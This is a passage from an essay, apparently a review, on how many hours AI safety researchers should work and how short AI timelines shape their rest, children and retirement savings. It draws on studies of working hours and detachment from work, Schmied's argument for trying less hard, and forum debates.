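| 40% | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| 60% | never | 5.0 |
| 70% | never | never |

Pencavel also found that, for the same number of hours, output was about 10% lower in weeks that included Sunday work. He estimated that workers produced slightly more in 48 hours over six days than in 70 hours over seven. When he accounted for Sunday work separately, output peaked at 68 hours a week instead of 63, which suggests that the lost rest day explained part of the drop in output that long hours seemed to cause.

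Pencavel admits that so few observations may look almost anecdotal to modern economists. A second set of records, on 43 women who did the hardest job in shell-making, shows no clear falling-off up to 63 hours a week, so the threshold probably varies with the worker and the task. The figures leave out people who were off sick, which may hide some of the damage, and workers may have suppressed their fatigue because of the war.

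It is unclear how much of this applies to AI safety research. Shells were easy to count and the army wanted all of them, but a researcher can spend 60 diligent hours on an experiment that doesn't answer her question, and she may take longer to notice if she is tired. Pencavel cites a study of hospital nurses, who were more likely to make errors on shifts of over 12 hours or in weeks of over 40. Nursing is closer to research than shell-making is, and the study suggests that in some kinds of work performance starts to suffer well before 49 hours a week. But researchers can also switch from hard thinking to email when they get tired, which the women making shells could not do, and they may have their best ideas on walks that aren't counted as working hours.

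The bigger problem is that the study compared weeks, while Shlegeris and Salamon were arguing about careers. Pencavel's *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (2016) went a little further by testing whether a long week leaves too little time to recover before the next one. Neither study can show whether someone who works 60 hours a week will still be in the field two years later.

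### Switching off in the evening

Shorter hours don't guarantee rest, since a person can leave the office at five and worry about AI until midnight. Psychologists call it detachment when people stop thinking about work in their free time. *A Meta-Analysis on Antecedents and Outcomes of Detachment from Work* (Wendsche and Lohmann-Haislah, 2017) combined 91 samples totaling 38,124 employees. People who detached more after work reported less exhaustion, better sleep and greater satisfaction with life, and they did somewhat better at their main tasks. These links were small to medium. Detachment had no significant link with motivation or bodily signs of stress. People who detached more also tended to be less creative and to do less for their workplace beyond their own tasks.

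The finding about creativity should interest researchers, who need new ideas more than most employees do, but it doesn't imply that they should worry about work all evening. *My Mind is Working Overtime*, a paper on how these concepts fit together, explains that a person may fail to detach because she is thinking about an interesting question or because she is still upset about an argument with a colleague. A mathematician who thinks about a proof in the bath and an engineer who lies awake worrying about the end of the world could both score low on detachment, though only the engineer seems to need help.

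Exhaustion may cause poor detachment as well as result from it. *Understanding the Detachment–Strain Relationship* describes a four-week diary study in which people who felt more exhausted were less able to detach, and another study in which high exhaustion was followed by less detachment six months later. Other studies found no such effect. If the effect is real, the people who most need advice to switch off will find it hardest to follow.

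For AI safety workers, the meta-analysis offers moderate support for keeping evenings free of anxious thoughts about work, and less for banning all thought about it. It has little bearing on whole days off or annual shutdowns, because Wendsche and Lohmann-Haislah left out studies of breaks longer than a day.

### A fixed day of rest

Ben Hoffman, in *Sabbath hard and go home* (2017), argued for a full day off each week, with rules close to those of the Orthodox Jewish Sabbath. He grew up in a liberal Jewish family and had thought the old rules silly. He hadn't seen why someone resting at home shouldn't write, or why people should walk to synagogue in bad weather when driving was more restful.

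He changed his mind on a camping trip, after he forgot to bring a spare battery and kept his phone mostly off. He could soon think about parts of his life that had been "too in motion" to get a grip on the day before, and he wished he had done it years earlier. He realised that if he had kept a Sabbath, he would have had a chance to step back within seven days of noticing a problem, and again every week after that.

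Hoffman thinks of work as keeping up with the world, paid or unpaid, and of leisure as time without a constant stream of demands. By that standard, reading a news feed is not leisure. An AI safety researcher who spends Saturday reading about the latest model is still working, even if she enjoys it.

Hoffman also thinks the inconvenience of the rules is useful. People who can't find time to prepare food a day ahead, or can't go a day without work, find out every week that something is wrong. Jewish law allows people to break the Sabbath when lives are at stake, but he suggests that those who break it every week should consider that they may be in a permanent state of emergency, and that this is not all right.

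The exception for saving lives is hard to apply to AI risk work, because many people in the field believe that everyone's life is always at stake and could claim the exception every Saturday. Salamon's question about how long an emergency will last suggests a way to limit the exception to emergencies like fires, which can't wait until Sunday, and exclude dangers that last for years.

Mowshowitz, who had discovered much the same thing on his own camping trip, replied that a blanket ban was necessary. People can tell themselves they know the difference between writing for pleasure and producing something for others, but he thought that without the ban they would eventually give in. He had begun with a modified Sabbath and kept changing it back towards the original. He tries not to decide anything on the day itself. If he is unsure whether to do something, he doesn't do it, and he waits until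 Sunday to revise the rule.

Without a fixed day of rest, exceptions multiply. On a Saturday morning, a researcher can say exactly what three hours of work would give her, perhaps a finished draft or a clear inbox, while the harm from losing a day of rest is vague and mostly comes later. If she decides afresh every week, she will usually choose work, even if the days of rest are worth more in total. A fixed day lets her decide once, for every Saturday, when no deadline is in front of her. It also helps the people around her, who can stop expecting replies. The drawback is that she will sometimes rest on a day when she should have worked.

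Jason Green-Lowe, another reader, liked the idea of the Sabbath as an alarm but doubted that rules were enough. At Orthodox gatherings, he wrote, prayers, meals and songs may leave a guest only two free hours, and the guest can still feel bound by other people's demands. A weekend without rules can go wrong in the same way, because people can fill it with a schedule of parties, meals and concerts. He had practised relaxing for years and still found it surprisingly hard. Hoffman agreed with these criticisms.

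These are all personal accounts. Pencavel's result on Sunday work is the closest to a measurement, but it comes from factory workers who had no phones to interrupt their rest. Still, it suggests that a seventh working day can add much less than it appears to.

### Long weeks and a shared break at AI companies

A day off is easier to keep if colleagues and competitors keep it too. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, compared AI work to elite sport in an essay on burnout. A former university rower replied that the best crews had built rest into their training, but that AI has no off-season or race calendar and every week brings something that feels urgent. A doctoral student described reading the essay on a Saturday night after spending the day catching up on new techniques. Nobody had forced the student to do this, but it seemed to the student that people were either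 fully committed or shut out of the interesting projects.

Some employees at the leading AI companies report working far more than 60 hours a week. In August 2026, the BBC contrasted the companies' talk of shorter working weeks with what their staff described (published in Spanish as BBC Mundo's *Las empresas de IA prometen que se trabajará menos*). According to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026), some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic said that big development pushes could last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week. Ninety hours is about 13 hours a day with no day off. The longest week in Pencavel's data was 72.5 hours, already well past the peak.

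A former technical employee of OpenAI, who left in 2025, told the BBC that they had worked at least 70 hours a week there. The job involved crisis meetings, weekends in the office and brutal performance reviews, according to a Chinese account of the BBC's story, IT之家's *科技领袖宣称AI将带来四天工作制，然而员工每周还要工作90小时* (2026). In 2026 OpenAI called on companies to try a four-day week without cutting pay, but the former employee said OpenAI never tried one while they worked there. They moved to another AI start-up, where they worked about 50 to 60 hours a week except during sprints. Shlegeris's example doesn't include this outcome, in which someone leaves a punishing job but stays in the industry.

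In July 2026 Lilian Weng, formerly of OpenAI and a co-founder of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, announced that she was stepping down because of prolonged stress and poor health. In a note to colleagues, which IT之家's *AI竞赛背后，从业者健康成为新代价* (2026) relayed from Business Insider, she wrote that she could no longer keep up the pace a start-up required and had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any other time in her life. She didn't name the illness, so outsiders can't tell how much her working hours contributed to it.

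OpenAI shut down for a week in the summer of 2025 so that its staff could recover. After WIRED reported the plan, Firstpost wrote that many employees had been working 80 hours a week and that executives would work through the break. TechRepublic's *‘Not Sitting Idly By’* was more cautious, reporting that "some" staff had been working "up to" 80 hours.

The week-long break came while Meta was recruiting OpenAI's researchers with very large offers. Gizmodo dismissed the idea that the break was about wellbeing and called it a strategic retreat in a war for talent. It could have been both, since tired employees are presumably easier to poach. According to TechRepublic, OpenAI's leaders warned staff that Meta might use the week to approach them and rush negotiations.

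When a whole company takes the same week off, nobody returns to a week of messages from colleagues who kept working. But one week off does little to reduce a person's average hours. Someone who works 80 hours in every other week of the year still averages about 78.5. A weekly rest day would give the same person 52 days off.

These reports concern AI companies as a whole, and their safety teams may work differently. Much of the pressure comes from launches and competition, so a 90-hour week at OpenAI or Anthropic is poor evidence that safety research needs such hours, or that safety researchers work them. Researchers who test models before release probably share the launch deadlines, and a later launch date might help them more than a personal rule about working on Saturdays.

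Independent safety organisations have more freedom to set their hours because they have no product launches, though CFAR's 60-hour weeks showed that this doesn't guarantee short hours. They could close every Saturday, or for a week each summer, without missing a release. They would also need to check what they reward when hiring, because applicants who know they are expected to work 60 hours a week will have good reason to ignore the days off.

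## Elias Schmied's argument for trying less hard

The sums about the 60-hour week assumed that every hour of AI safety work does some good. Elias Schmied doubts that anyone can rely on this. In *A simple argument for trying less hard*, which he posted on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum in June 2026, he reasons roughly as follows:

1. People who work on AI safety are very unsure whether their work does more good than harm.
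2. They should therefore guard their judgement closely, to avoid doing harm on balance.
3. Trying very hard distorts judgement. It encourages motivated reasoning, in which people find reasons for what they already want to believe, and it uses up the slack they need to question what they are doing.
4. Other things being equal, they should therefore try less hard.

Schmied's argument for slowing down applies even to a researcher who could work 80 hours a week for decades without tiring, because it does not depend on burnout.

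Schmied's conclusion holds only "other things being equal", and he refuses to say how much less hard anyone should try. He doesn't know how hard different groups are trying now, and he allows that the arguments for trying even harder may outweigh his own. He also told a commenter that he doesn't endorse doing nothing. A person could accept all four steps of his argument, weigh them against a close deadline, and still work 60 hours a week.

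### Why it applies more to AI safety than to global health

Schmied lists eight ways in which AI safety work could backfire. He is sceptical of several of them and admits that he has barely argued for any, but he thinks nobody can ignore them.

Rules that leave powerful AI in a few hands make authoritarian rule more likely, while rules that spread it widely make misuse more likely. In *Quotes*, Anthony DiGiovanni's collection of remarks on how AI safety work could backfire, the podcast host Rob Wiblin says the right policy depends on how likely people are to lose control of AI. He says similarly well-informed people put the chance anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. People at opposite ends of that range can therefore disagree about whether a policy would prevent a disaster or is reckless.

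Schmied also argues that safety work can create a false sense of security if it is misleading or not useful enough. A passage by Wei Dai in the same collection suggests that successful work could do harm too. Company leaders are unlikely to release an AI system while it has a problem they can understand. Solving that problem brings the release forward and leaves less time for the problems they can't see.

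Schmied's best-known example is that AI safety work may speed up AI. Concern about safety contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Schmied supports the list with a remark by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, Wiblin asked whether a well-defined safety project could have 60/40 odds of doing good, or only about 51/49. Karnofsky thought the odds were "worse than 51/49", and expected them to move closer to even as people discovered more considerations. He suggested farm animal welfare or global poverty to anyone who wanted a smaller but more dependable effect. But he also called AI safety a great cause and said he was excited to work in it.

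Judgement matters more when the odds of helping are nearly even, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose that help and harm would be equally large, and that output rises in proportion to hours. The expected value of a week's work is then *h*(2*p* − 1), where *h* is the hours worked and *p* is the chance that the work helps. If *p* is 95%, as it might be for handing out malaria nets, moving from 35 hours to 60 does more good unless the longer week lowers *p* to about 76%. If *p* is 60%, a drop to about 56% cancels the gain. At 51%, a drop of less than half a percentage point is enough. But there is also more to gain from thinking at 51%, because raising *p* to 52% would do as much good as doubling the hours.

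Vasco, a commenter on the EA Forum, questioned the contrast with global health, arguing that if long-term effects matter for AI safety, they should matter for global health too. Schmied answered that he was comparing people with different aims. Longtermists, who mainly want to improve the far future, face more uncertainty than people who want to reduce suffering now. The uncertainty depends on how far ahead a person is looking as well as on the cause. Wiblin said something similar when talking to Karnofsky. Over a billion years 51/49 sounded realistic to him, but over 20 to 50 years he thought some safety work had reached 60/40, although most of it would probably make no difference. Karnofsky agreed that a smaller scope made 60/40 more reasonable. An AI safety worker who mainly wants people alive today to survive the next few decades therefore has less reason to slow down than a longtermist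 does.

DiGiovanni's own view is a problem for the step from uncertainty to vigilance. He doubts that anyone can weigh a project's good and bad effects precisely enough to say, without an arbitrary choice, whether it helps on balance. If he is right, a rested researcher can't tell 51% from 49% any better than a tired one, and protecting her judgement gains little. Schmied is less pessimistic, and in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026) he puts the chance that AI safety has done more good than harm so far at perhaps 60%, though he says his estimate could easily change. Good judgement could also catch plainer mistakes, such as antagonising a legislator or publishing a technique that mostly helps companies build stronger models, even if nobody can work out the overall long-run effect.

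### Slack as room to notice things

Half of Schmied's case against effort is that it uses up slack. Raymond Arnold, who posts as Raemon, had already written about slack in *Slack gives you space to notice/reflect on subtle things*, after his team at Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, had taken on many difficult projects at once. He had valued slack because it kept resources in reserve, left room for several surprises at once, made life less unpleasant and helped people live up to their principles. His friend John Wentworth told him that the point of slack was instead to give people space to notice subtle things and think about them.

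Raemon divides what people do into deliberate projects, rest, and noticing things that aren't immediately relevant to either. When too much is happening, urgent problems force people to attend to their projects. If they neglect rest for too long, exhaustion forces them to stop, perhaps for a week. Nothing forces them to notice things, so they give that up first, and they can't feel the loss because they don't know what they would have noticed. He thinks this matters most for problems that people don't yet know how to solve, and his first example is AI alignment.

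One reader had been trying to fill two jobs at work and realised on holiday that one of them needed a different description. The problem was months old, but the reader had been too overworked to notice it.

Schmied worries that an overworked researcher may be doing harm without knowing it, not just missing a good idea, as in Raemon's account. He thinks that Raemon, like Salamon with her point about poor maps, treats AI safety work as surely good once someone finds the right kind, though he admits that this is a caricature. His argument doesn't depend on alignment being hard, because work on an easy problem could still backfire. Salamon's later writing comes closer to his view. Schmied also thinks researchers miss their mistakes because of motivated reasoning as well as lack of time. On Raemon's account, a free afternoon might be enough to spot a mistake, but someone who badly wants her plan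 to be right may spend the afternoon thinking of new reasons for it.

### Does effort distort judgement?

Schmied offers little support for his claim that pushing towards a goal distorts the evidence, and he cites no study. In a footnote, he calls the claim well known in psychology and adds that Opus 4.8, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote the sentence that makes it.

Schmied also appeals to active inference, a theory of the brain that treats both beliefs and desires as expectations about the world. He finds that the frustration of not getting what he wants feels much like surprise, and concludes that people find it deeply hard to distinguish what they want from what they believe. He calls part of this speculative, but if it is right, resolving to be more objective may not be enough.

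Readers of the LessWrong version of *A simple argument for trying less hard* disagreed about this. One replied that beliefs are about what is already true and wants are about what isn't, so "the difference could hardly be more stark". Another pointed to *The Logic of Decision* by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, and argued that wanting and believing are related, because to want something is to want it to be true, but that people can still easily tell them apart. A third sided with Schmied and observed that "I expect you to" can express either a prediction or a demand.

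The objectors seem right that people can tell hoping from believing when they try, but motivated reasoning doesn't require confusing them. A researcher can know the difference between hoping her method works and believing it does, and still check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones.

A bigger gap in the argument is that people can work less for something without wanting it any less. If desire distorts judgement, cutting a researcher's hours from 60 to 35 may leave the distortion as it was, because she may want her project to succeed just as much. Shorter hours may also leave other likely causes in place, such as having told her friends for years that the project matters, owing her standing in the field to it, or holding shares in the company that pays her. As 80,000 Hours notes, Karnofsky's wife, for example, co-founded Anthropic and is its president, which gives him a large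 financial stake in its success wherever he works, and presumably however many hours he works. He still describes the odds of harm as nearly even, so a stake like that doesn't always stop people from seeing that their work could do damage.

Simply comparing people who work long hours with people who work short ones wouldn't settle the matter either. People who are already sure of their work may choose to do more of it, so confidence could cause the long hours.

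### What people would do with the time

The other half of the case against effort, the loss of slack, is more plausible, because someone with no spare hours has no time to reflect. But having spare hours doesn't guarantee that people will use them to reflect, as Ben Pace's doubts about how people use their spare time suggested. A chief executive who read Raemon's essay said that he used to have his best ideas on long drives, but that they became much rarer after he began listening to audiobooks in the car. Another reader had the opposite problem, and said that with too much slack he thought about how to work instead of working.

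Michael, an early commenter on the EA Forum, thought the argument was obviously correct in retrospect but disliked its label. Questioning one's plans can be hard work, so he suggested trying less hard only at "rocketing in a particular pre-determined direction". Schmied was also unhappy with his framing, though he repeated that a conscious effort to be objective may not achieve what easing off would. Michael's wording seems better because it would allow a researcher to work 60 hours a week and spend six of them looking for signs that her project does harm, which Schmied's title would discourage.

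### Who would slow down

People who already doubt their own work are the most likely to take Schmied's advice. One of his LessWrong readers expected the people with the most distorted judgement to resist it most, because accepting it would mean giving up some control. The advice could then make the field's overall judgement worse. If five careful researchers and five careless ones each work 50 hours a week, and only the careful ones cut back to 35, the careful researchers' share of the field's work falls from 50% to about 41%.

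Schmied nearly raises this problem in a reply to Toby, another EA Forum commenter. He guesses that the most influential people are also among those who try the hardest, since effort is a large part of why people succeed. He calls this a cause for more worry. It is a good reason to want those people to ease off, but if they don't, a careful person who slows down may lose influence to them.

In his later list, Schmied sets aside a related danger, that AI safety efforts mostly slow down the companies that care about safety. He thinks Anthropic has partly disproved this by taking the lead. He may be right about companies, but we can't infer much from Anthropic's lead about who has influence within the safety field.

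### Judgement from other people

Toby's main objection was that the group's judgement matters more than any one member's. He compared the field to a court, where each lawyer argues for a conclusion somebody else has chosen and the better argument is supposed to win. On this view, many people could work single-mindedly on rival plans as long as the field chose well among them.

Schmied doubted that a group could judge well if none of its members did. A business that misreads its customers eventually fails, but nobody gets feedback about their effect on the far future, and nothing forces a harmful AI safety project to close. He also thought that people in the field said too little about most of the dangers on his list, which they would presumably discuss more if the best arguments reliably won. The comparison with a court is also weak because the field has no equivalent of a judge.

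Outside review might help a researcher notice if her work is harmful, and it would take much less time than shorter hours would. A researcher who cuts her week from 60 hours to 35 gives up about 1,200 hours over a 48-week year. Her organisation could instead pay someone to spend two full weeks, a fifteenth of that time, making the best case that her project does harm. The reviewer would need to have no stake in the project, and such a person may be hard to find in a field where people share donors, offices and friends. Review also wouldn't help with the small decisions a researcher makes every day.

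Schmied said he would have more respect for someone who works extremely hard if she said openly that she can't think clearly about what she is doing, and that others should be careful about listening to her. He said he had never seen anyone do this.

Toby also argued that doing less isn't neutral, because people are responsible for what they fail to prevent as well as what they cause. If trying hard has nearly even odds of helping, holding back may have similar odds. Schmied agreed that the distortion was one consideration among many.

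Few people took part in these discussions. At an early count, the essay had 22 points and three comments on the EA Forum, where the most popular post from the same two weeks had 351 points. The later list reached 52 points. It mostly repeats the essay's examples of how safety work could backfire and leaves out the advice to try less hard.

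## Slow and fast lives: the debate over life outside work

Schmied wanted people to ease off so that they would judge their work better. The reasons for slowing down given by Sarah, who writes the Substack newsletter Longer Ramblings, mostly have nothing to do with work. Her essay *A defence of slowness at the end of the world* argues that people trying to reduce the risk from AI should work as if time were short, but shouldn't live that way. Her friend Rafael Ruiz, a philosopher then studying for a PhD, thinks ambitious people should live fast too. His essay *Live like you only have 10 years left*, also on the EA Forum, became an indirect reply to hers.

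### Sarah's reasons for living slowly

Sarah describes living in a slow world, where there will always be another weekend and she can let a day slip by, and a fast one, where life as she knows it has less than ten years left. She can stand the fast world for minutes or hours before her mind snaps back, "like I’m pulling my hand out of ice water". She recommends the slow world, though she admits it is a form of denial.

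Her main reason is other people. Sarah fears that anyone who expects the world to end in two years will be half-hearted in celebrating a friend's engagement or grieving for someone, because both involve picturing the decades that follow. A contributor to the LessWrong thread *How has internalising a post-AGI world affected your current choices?* was frustrated at spending little time with family and friends despite expecting them to be gone within years. The contributor also found other people's company addictive and mostly a waste of time, so the forecast may have had little to do with how rarely they saw family and friends.

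Sarah also thinks a countdown leads to bad decisions. She borrows a point from Spencer Greenberg of Clearer Thinking, who wrote that people who believe they have only one option may cling to it, even if it is the wrong job or an abusive relationship. She thinks people who believe they have very little time make a similar mistake. They may spend money or drink in ways they regret, and overlook opportunities that take years to produce results.

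Her last reason is taste. She likes coffee in bed on Sundays, television shows she has seen before, and the same pub with her housemates every other weekend. Living without a guaranteed tomorrow makes her anxious and doesn't motivate her. She accepts that others may feel the opposite, and that thinking about short timelines has sometimes made her appreciate the world more.

The only commenter on the forum agreed, and saw "a subtle self-satisfaction in predicting the end of the world". The commenter added that if the effort to make AI safe succeeds, people will have to live in the world afterwards, so it matters how they treat each other during that effort.

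### Ruiz's reasons for living fast

Ruiz sometimes wishes he could stop time, watch Netflix and get fit, but he regards the slow world as a way of avoiding the issue. AI might end scarcity and disease, or it might wipe out all life on Earth. Either way, he thinks the important decisions will come soon and very few people are trying to influence them, so those people should live fast to multiply their impact. He treats time as interchangeable, so an evening at the pub could have gone to something more important. But his argument depends on "setting burnout aside", which is a large omission because people usually take evenings off to avoid burnout.

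Ruiz also finds much of the slow life dull. Weddings all seem the same to him, and he could live without them. He thinks small pleasures are fine in moderation, but they aren't what makes his life worth living. He cares about the big questions in philosophy, politics and science. One commenter asked whether the value of big things rests on the value of small everyday ones. Ruiz replied that his concern for others comes more from a principle of impartiality than from empathy. For example, he cares about the suffering of insects without feeling any warmth towards them. Impartiality explains why he might put strangers ahead of his friends, but an impartial person still needs some idea of what makes a stranger's life go well, and weddings are part of that for many people.

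Ruiz thinks living fast would require him to move to San Francisco, which he visited once and disliked for its poverty, cars and public transport. He is tempted anyway because people are building AI there, and even in London he finds those around him too slow.

Several readers objected. One said that working faster doesn't necessarily increase impact, because hard problems need feedback, time to reflect and chances to change course, and that Ruiz seemed to be cramming in more information when he should have been setting priorities. Another recognised much of his description from their own experience of mania and hypomania, including the racing thoughts, the long hours and the sense of having a special role in humanity's future. This reader was careful not to diagnose Ruiz, but warned that grandiose delusions are hard to tell from sound conclusions when the work really might affect everyone.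 A third accepted that time may be short but concluded, unlike Ruiz, that good experiences matter more if there isn't much life left.

### Where they disagree

Sarah and Ruiz are each answering three questions at once: what makes a life good, what keeps a person working, and what the world needs from a few people in unusual positions. Their disagreement on the first is mostly a matter of taste, so both could be right. Sarah enjoys repetition and Ruiz doesn't, and both say that other people may be different.

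What keeps a person working is a factual question, but neither Sarah nor Ruiz offers evidence beyond their own experience. Research on switching off after work gives some support to Sarah's view, but it gives less reason to worry about someone like Ruiz, who thinks about AI in the evening because it interests him.

Sarah and Ruiz disagree less than they seem to about what the world needs. Sarah agrees that people working on AI risk should work fast. Ruiz thinks that living fast may suit only a small minority, though he adds that the majority should perhaps rethink their priorities too. He also told a commenter that he would give very different advice if he worked directly on AI safety, where it might be best to dig deeply into one topic. His advice was meant for people like himself, who hope to have influence by writing for the public about many fields. A safety researcher could therefore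 reasonably follow Sarah, while an essayist who finds social events like weddings boring could reasonably follow Ruiz.

Ruiz and Sarah still disagree about someone who likes the pub but could also do something useful with the evening. Ruiz would want her to give up some of those evenings, while Sarah would want her to go and forget about AI while she is there. The answer depends on how much good another evening of work would do and how long she could keep working the extra evenings, and neither of them estimates these.

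### Children

Sarah can pretend for an evening that the future is long. This is harder for a couple deciding whether to have a child, because a child commits them for about 18 years and they may lose the chance if they wait too long.

In a comment on her 2022 essay about emergencies, Salamon described how she had made this decision. In about 2016 she really wanted to try for a child, but she thought she probably shouldn't, because AI might come soon and she could help make it safe. She knew that giving this up might harm her, so she questioned her gut feelings with every technique she knew and consulted everyone around her who seemed likely to understand the psychology. Her gut feeling seemed to be that she should wait and hope to have a child after the singularity, when AI would have transformed the world. The people she consulted mostly thought her reasoning was sound. When she asked again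 a few years later whether the decision had harmed her, they mostly thought it hadn't.

Even so, after a while she fell into "a sort of bleached out depression" and had trouble caring about anything. She found it harder to mean what she did and easier to go through the motions. She came to believe that her decision was partly the cause, although she found the connection very hard to see directly. She now advises people to be careful with any plan for reaching their deepest goals that their gut doesn't believe in, and warns that it can be hard to know what their gut believes.

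Bensinger was sad to hear this, and wondered whether he or people he knew were making a similar mistake. He suggested two explanations. People may discount the future more steeply at a gut level than when they reason about it, so that a child after the singularity counts for very little. Or they may just have a gut-level desire for a child before 45 or so, and no promise of something better later will satisfy them. He thought it could be wise for people to have children because an important part of them needs to, even if this does nothing to reduce the risk from AI.

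One person's story can't show that postponing a child causes depression. In those years Salamon was also scared about AI all the time, and worked at an organisation where many of the staff put in 60 hours a week. Either could have worn her down, and she can't know how she would have felt as the mother of a small child in the same job. But her story suggests that someone can check carefully and still miss the harm. A woman who puts off having a child today, after thinking hard and finding that she feels fine, is roughly where Salamon was in 2016. The forecast matters too, because the singularity Salamon was waiting for still hadn't come by 2026, when a child born in 2017 would have turned nine.

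Jurkovic, whose deadline for useful work is among the shortest in the field, expects not to have children. In *Mourning a life without AI*, from late 2025, he says he had hoped to raise a family in a world like today's. He thinks AI will more likely than not kill everyone within 20 years. If people survive, they might be able to have a family life in a simulation, but he doesn't want that either. It would feel less real to him, and the simulated children would either have no feelings or have been forced into a worse world than they could have had. One reader asked why he wouldn't raise real children in the real world if it turned out so well.

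In the comments on *Mourning a life without AI*, a commenter called Nina objected that Jurkovic didn't want a family, which isn't the same as being unable to have one. She gave him a better than 90% chance of raising children in a fairly normal way. Their disagreement turned out to be mostly about forecasts. Jurkovic put the chance of superintelligence in their lifetimes at about 85% and the chance of doom at about two-thirds. Nina gave superintelligence a 1% chance of arriving within 20 years, and a 5% chance of killing everyone within a century of being built. His estimates imply that most children born now won't grow up, whereas hers imply that AI is probably less dangerous to a child than ordinary accidents are.

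Some readers thought that people could reasonably have children even if Jurkovic was right. One pointed out that around half of all children ever born died before 15. Another would rather "lose a war with one more person on my team". The parent of a two-year-old boy wrote that if the world ended tomorrow, they would still have loved those two years, and that the boy would prefer having lived them to never existing. An opponent of having children replied that parents in the past at least expected their children to grow up, and that nobody sets out to have a child they know will die at ten. Agreeing on a forecast of AI would not resolve these readers' disagreement about whether a short life is worth starting.

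Yadav's *My kids won't be workers*, another essay on the EA Forum, is more hopeful but also recommends waiting. Yadav would probably have children only after AGI arrives, to see its effects first, and expects to make the decision in their thirties. Waiting makes sense if those effects will be clear within a few years. But if AGI arrives in 2045, Yadav may have waited too long. Salamon was especially nervous about people who make such plans near the end of their fertile years.

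Children take time, which gives people who work on AI safety a further reason to hesitate. In *Would you have a baby in 2024?*, a LessWrong thread, a parent of four wouldn't decide against children because of AI, but another contributor thought they might be a worse idea for people doing alignment work. A respondent to an older EA Forum thread, *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, had acted on similar reasoning. The respondent's timelines shortened sharply in 2020, and the respondent and their partner put off a second child indefinitely, although both badly wanted one. The respondent was also spending two-thirds of the time in San Francisco for work while their family lived in Boston. With the 30-year timelines they had in 2019, the respondent would probably have settled in Boston, even if the work suffered somewhat. They reported small flashes of sadness every day.

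An even more extreme case is "Henry", an AI researcher who thinks there is about a 50% chance that AI will threaten all human life within a few years. According to Briefly's *Get hot, do drugs, build a bunker*, he has sworn off romantic relationships and gives a third of his income to AI safety non-profits. "Henry" is a pseudonym, according to Holistic News' *Are They Warning Us, or Selling Fear?*, so outsiders can't follow up on how the choice works out for him.

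A few people may do enough good with the extra time to justify choices like these, but colleagues could start to treat the choice as proof of commitment. Julia Wise, in *Raising children on the eve of AI* (2024), doubts theories that parenthood makes people more productive, especially mothers. But she thinks it would be corrosive for a field to take forgoing children as a sign of dedication, and suggests spending a lot on childcare as a compromise. Her own children go to school as usual, partly because the pandemic made her think they would be no happier out of school. The family travels more, since life might be short.

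Parents with no connection to AI safety work now face the question too. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes a mother who came across apocalyptic warnings about AI on her phone while walking home from her children's school. Most such parents can do little about AI, so they have no reason to give up family time to work on it.

### Savings

It is easier to compromise over saving than over having a child, because people can save half as much as usual, while having a child is a yes-or-no decision. Some people have stopped saving altogether. According to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hasn't paid into his 401(k), an American workplace pension account, for ten years. He thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left.

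Soares must have stopped saving at about the time Salamon decided against having a child. Someone who had saved $10,000 a year since then, earning 5% above inflation, would now have about $126,000. A person who doesn't save gets some of that value back by spending the money or giving it away. But a decade of contributions is a large bet, and someone who learns at 60 that they were wrong can't easily replace the money.

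Some people avoid a 401(k) for reasons other than expecting to die young. In Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks said he kept his money out of one so that he could reach it in a disaster. A contributor to the older EA Forum thread had a partial answer to this concern. Savers can withdraw their contributions to a Roth account, another kind of American retirement account, at any time, and they pay no tax on the gains. The contributor thought this made it better than an ordinary taxable account even for someone certain that the world would end by 2030.

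Annapurna (2026) posted *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* on LessWrong on 18 November 2026, about a week after the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts. Both early replies favoured saving. StanislavKrym argued that the chance that AI might leave most people in a permanent underclass was hardly a reason to save less. Ustice had become more careful with money, and thought that even someone who sees an 80% chance of dying within two years should prepare to survive, since survivors could have decades left to pay for.

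A contributor to *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?* plans mainly for a world in which AGI doesn't arrive, expecting that if it does, it will either fix everything or kill everyone, and personal savings won't matter in either case. *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* starts from much the same two outcomes and advises people in their thirties or younger to spend their money now, because a dollar will usually do them more good today than after 2050. It doesn't recommend maxing out credit cards, however. It also advises them to avoid motorcycles, because people who survive until AI transforms medicine could live far longer than usual.

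*How much money should we be saving for retirement?* proposes a rule between these extremes, under which people estimate the chance that transformative AI will *not* have arrived by the time they retire, and save that percentage of what they normally would. Someone who puts the chance at 40% and would normally save 15% of her income would save 6%.

A simple model shows when this works. Suppose savings matter only if transformative AI hasn't arrived, and losing a tenth of her spending hurts her equally whether she is rich or poor. She should then save about 6.6%, close to what the rule gives. But if she dreads poverty in old age much more than she would miss luxuries now (a relative risk aversion of 3 rather than 1), she should save about 11.5%. She should save even more if she thinks, like StanislavKrym, that money could matter after AI arrives. The rule is therefore probably a minimum for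 cautious people, and it supports saving nothing only for someone who is almost certain she will never retire in an ordinary world.

People have been nearly that certain before. Nielsen (2026), in *No Need for Retirement When Utopia Is Around the Corner*, quotes Daniel Ellsberg's memoir of his early years at the RAND Corporation, where he worked on nuclear war. He and a colleague, Alain Enthoven, were in their late twenties and turned down a generous pension plan because neither believed he would live to collect it. Ellsberg died in 2023, aged 92, having gone without the pension. His survival doesn't prove that he misjudged the odds, since a nuclear war could have been likely even though it didn't happen.

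## Toby Ord's case for planning across decades

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, worries that some people in AI safety are planning their careers around one possible future, much as Ellsberg and Enthoven did when they gave up a pension that would have paid off in another. In *Broad Timelines*, his Forethought essay, he argues that nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, or is likely to know until it is almost here. He concludes that plans should allow for it arriving next year or decades from now.

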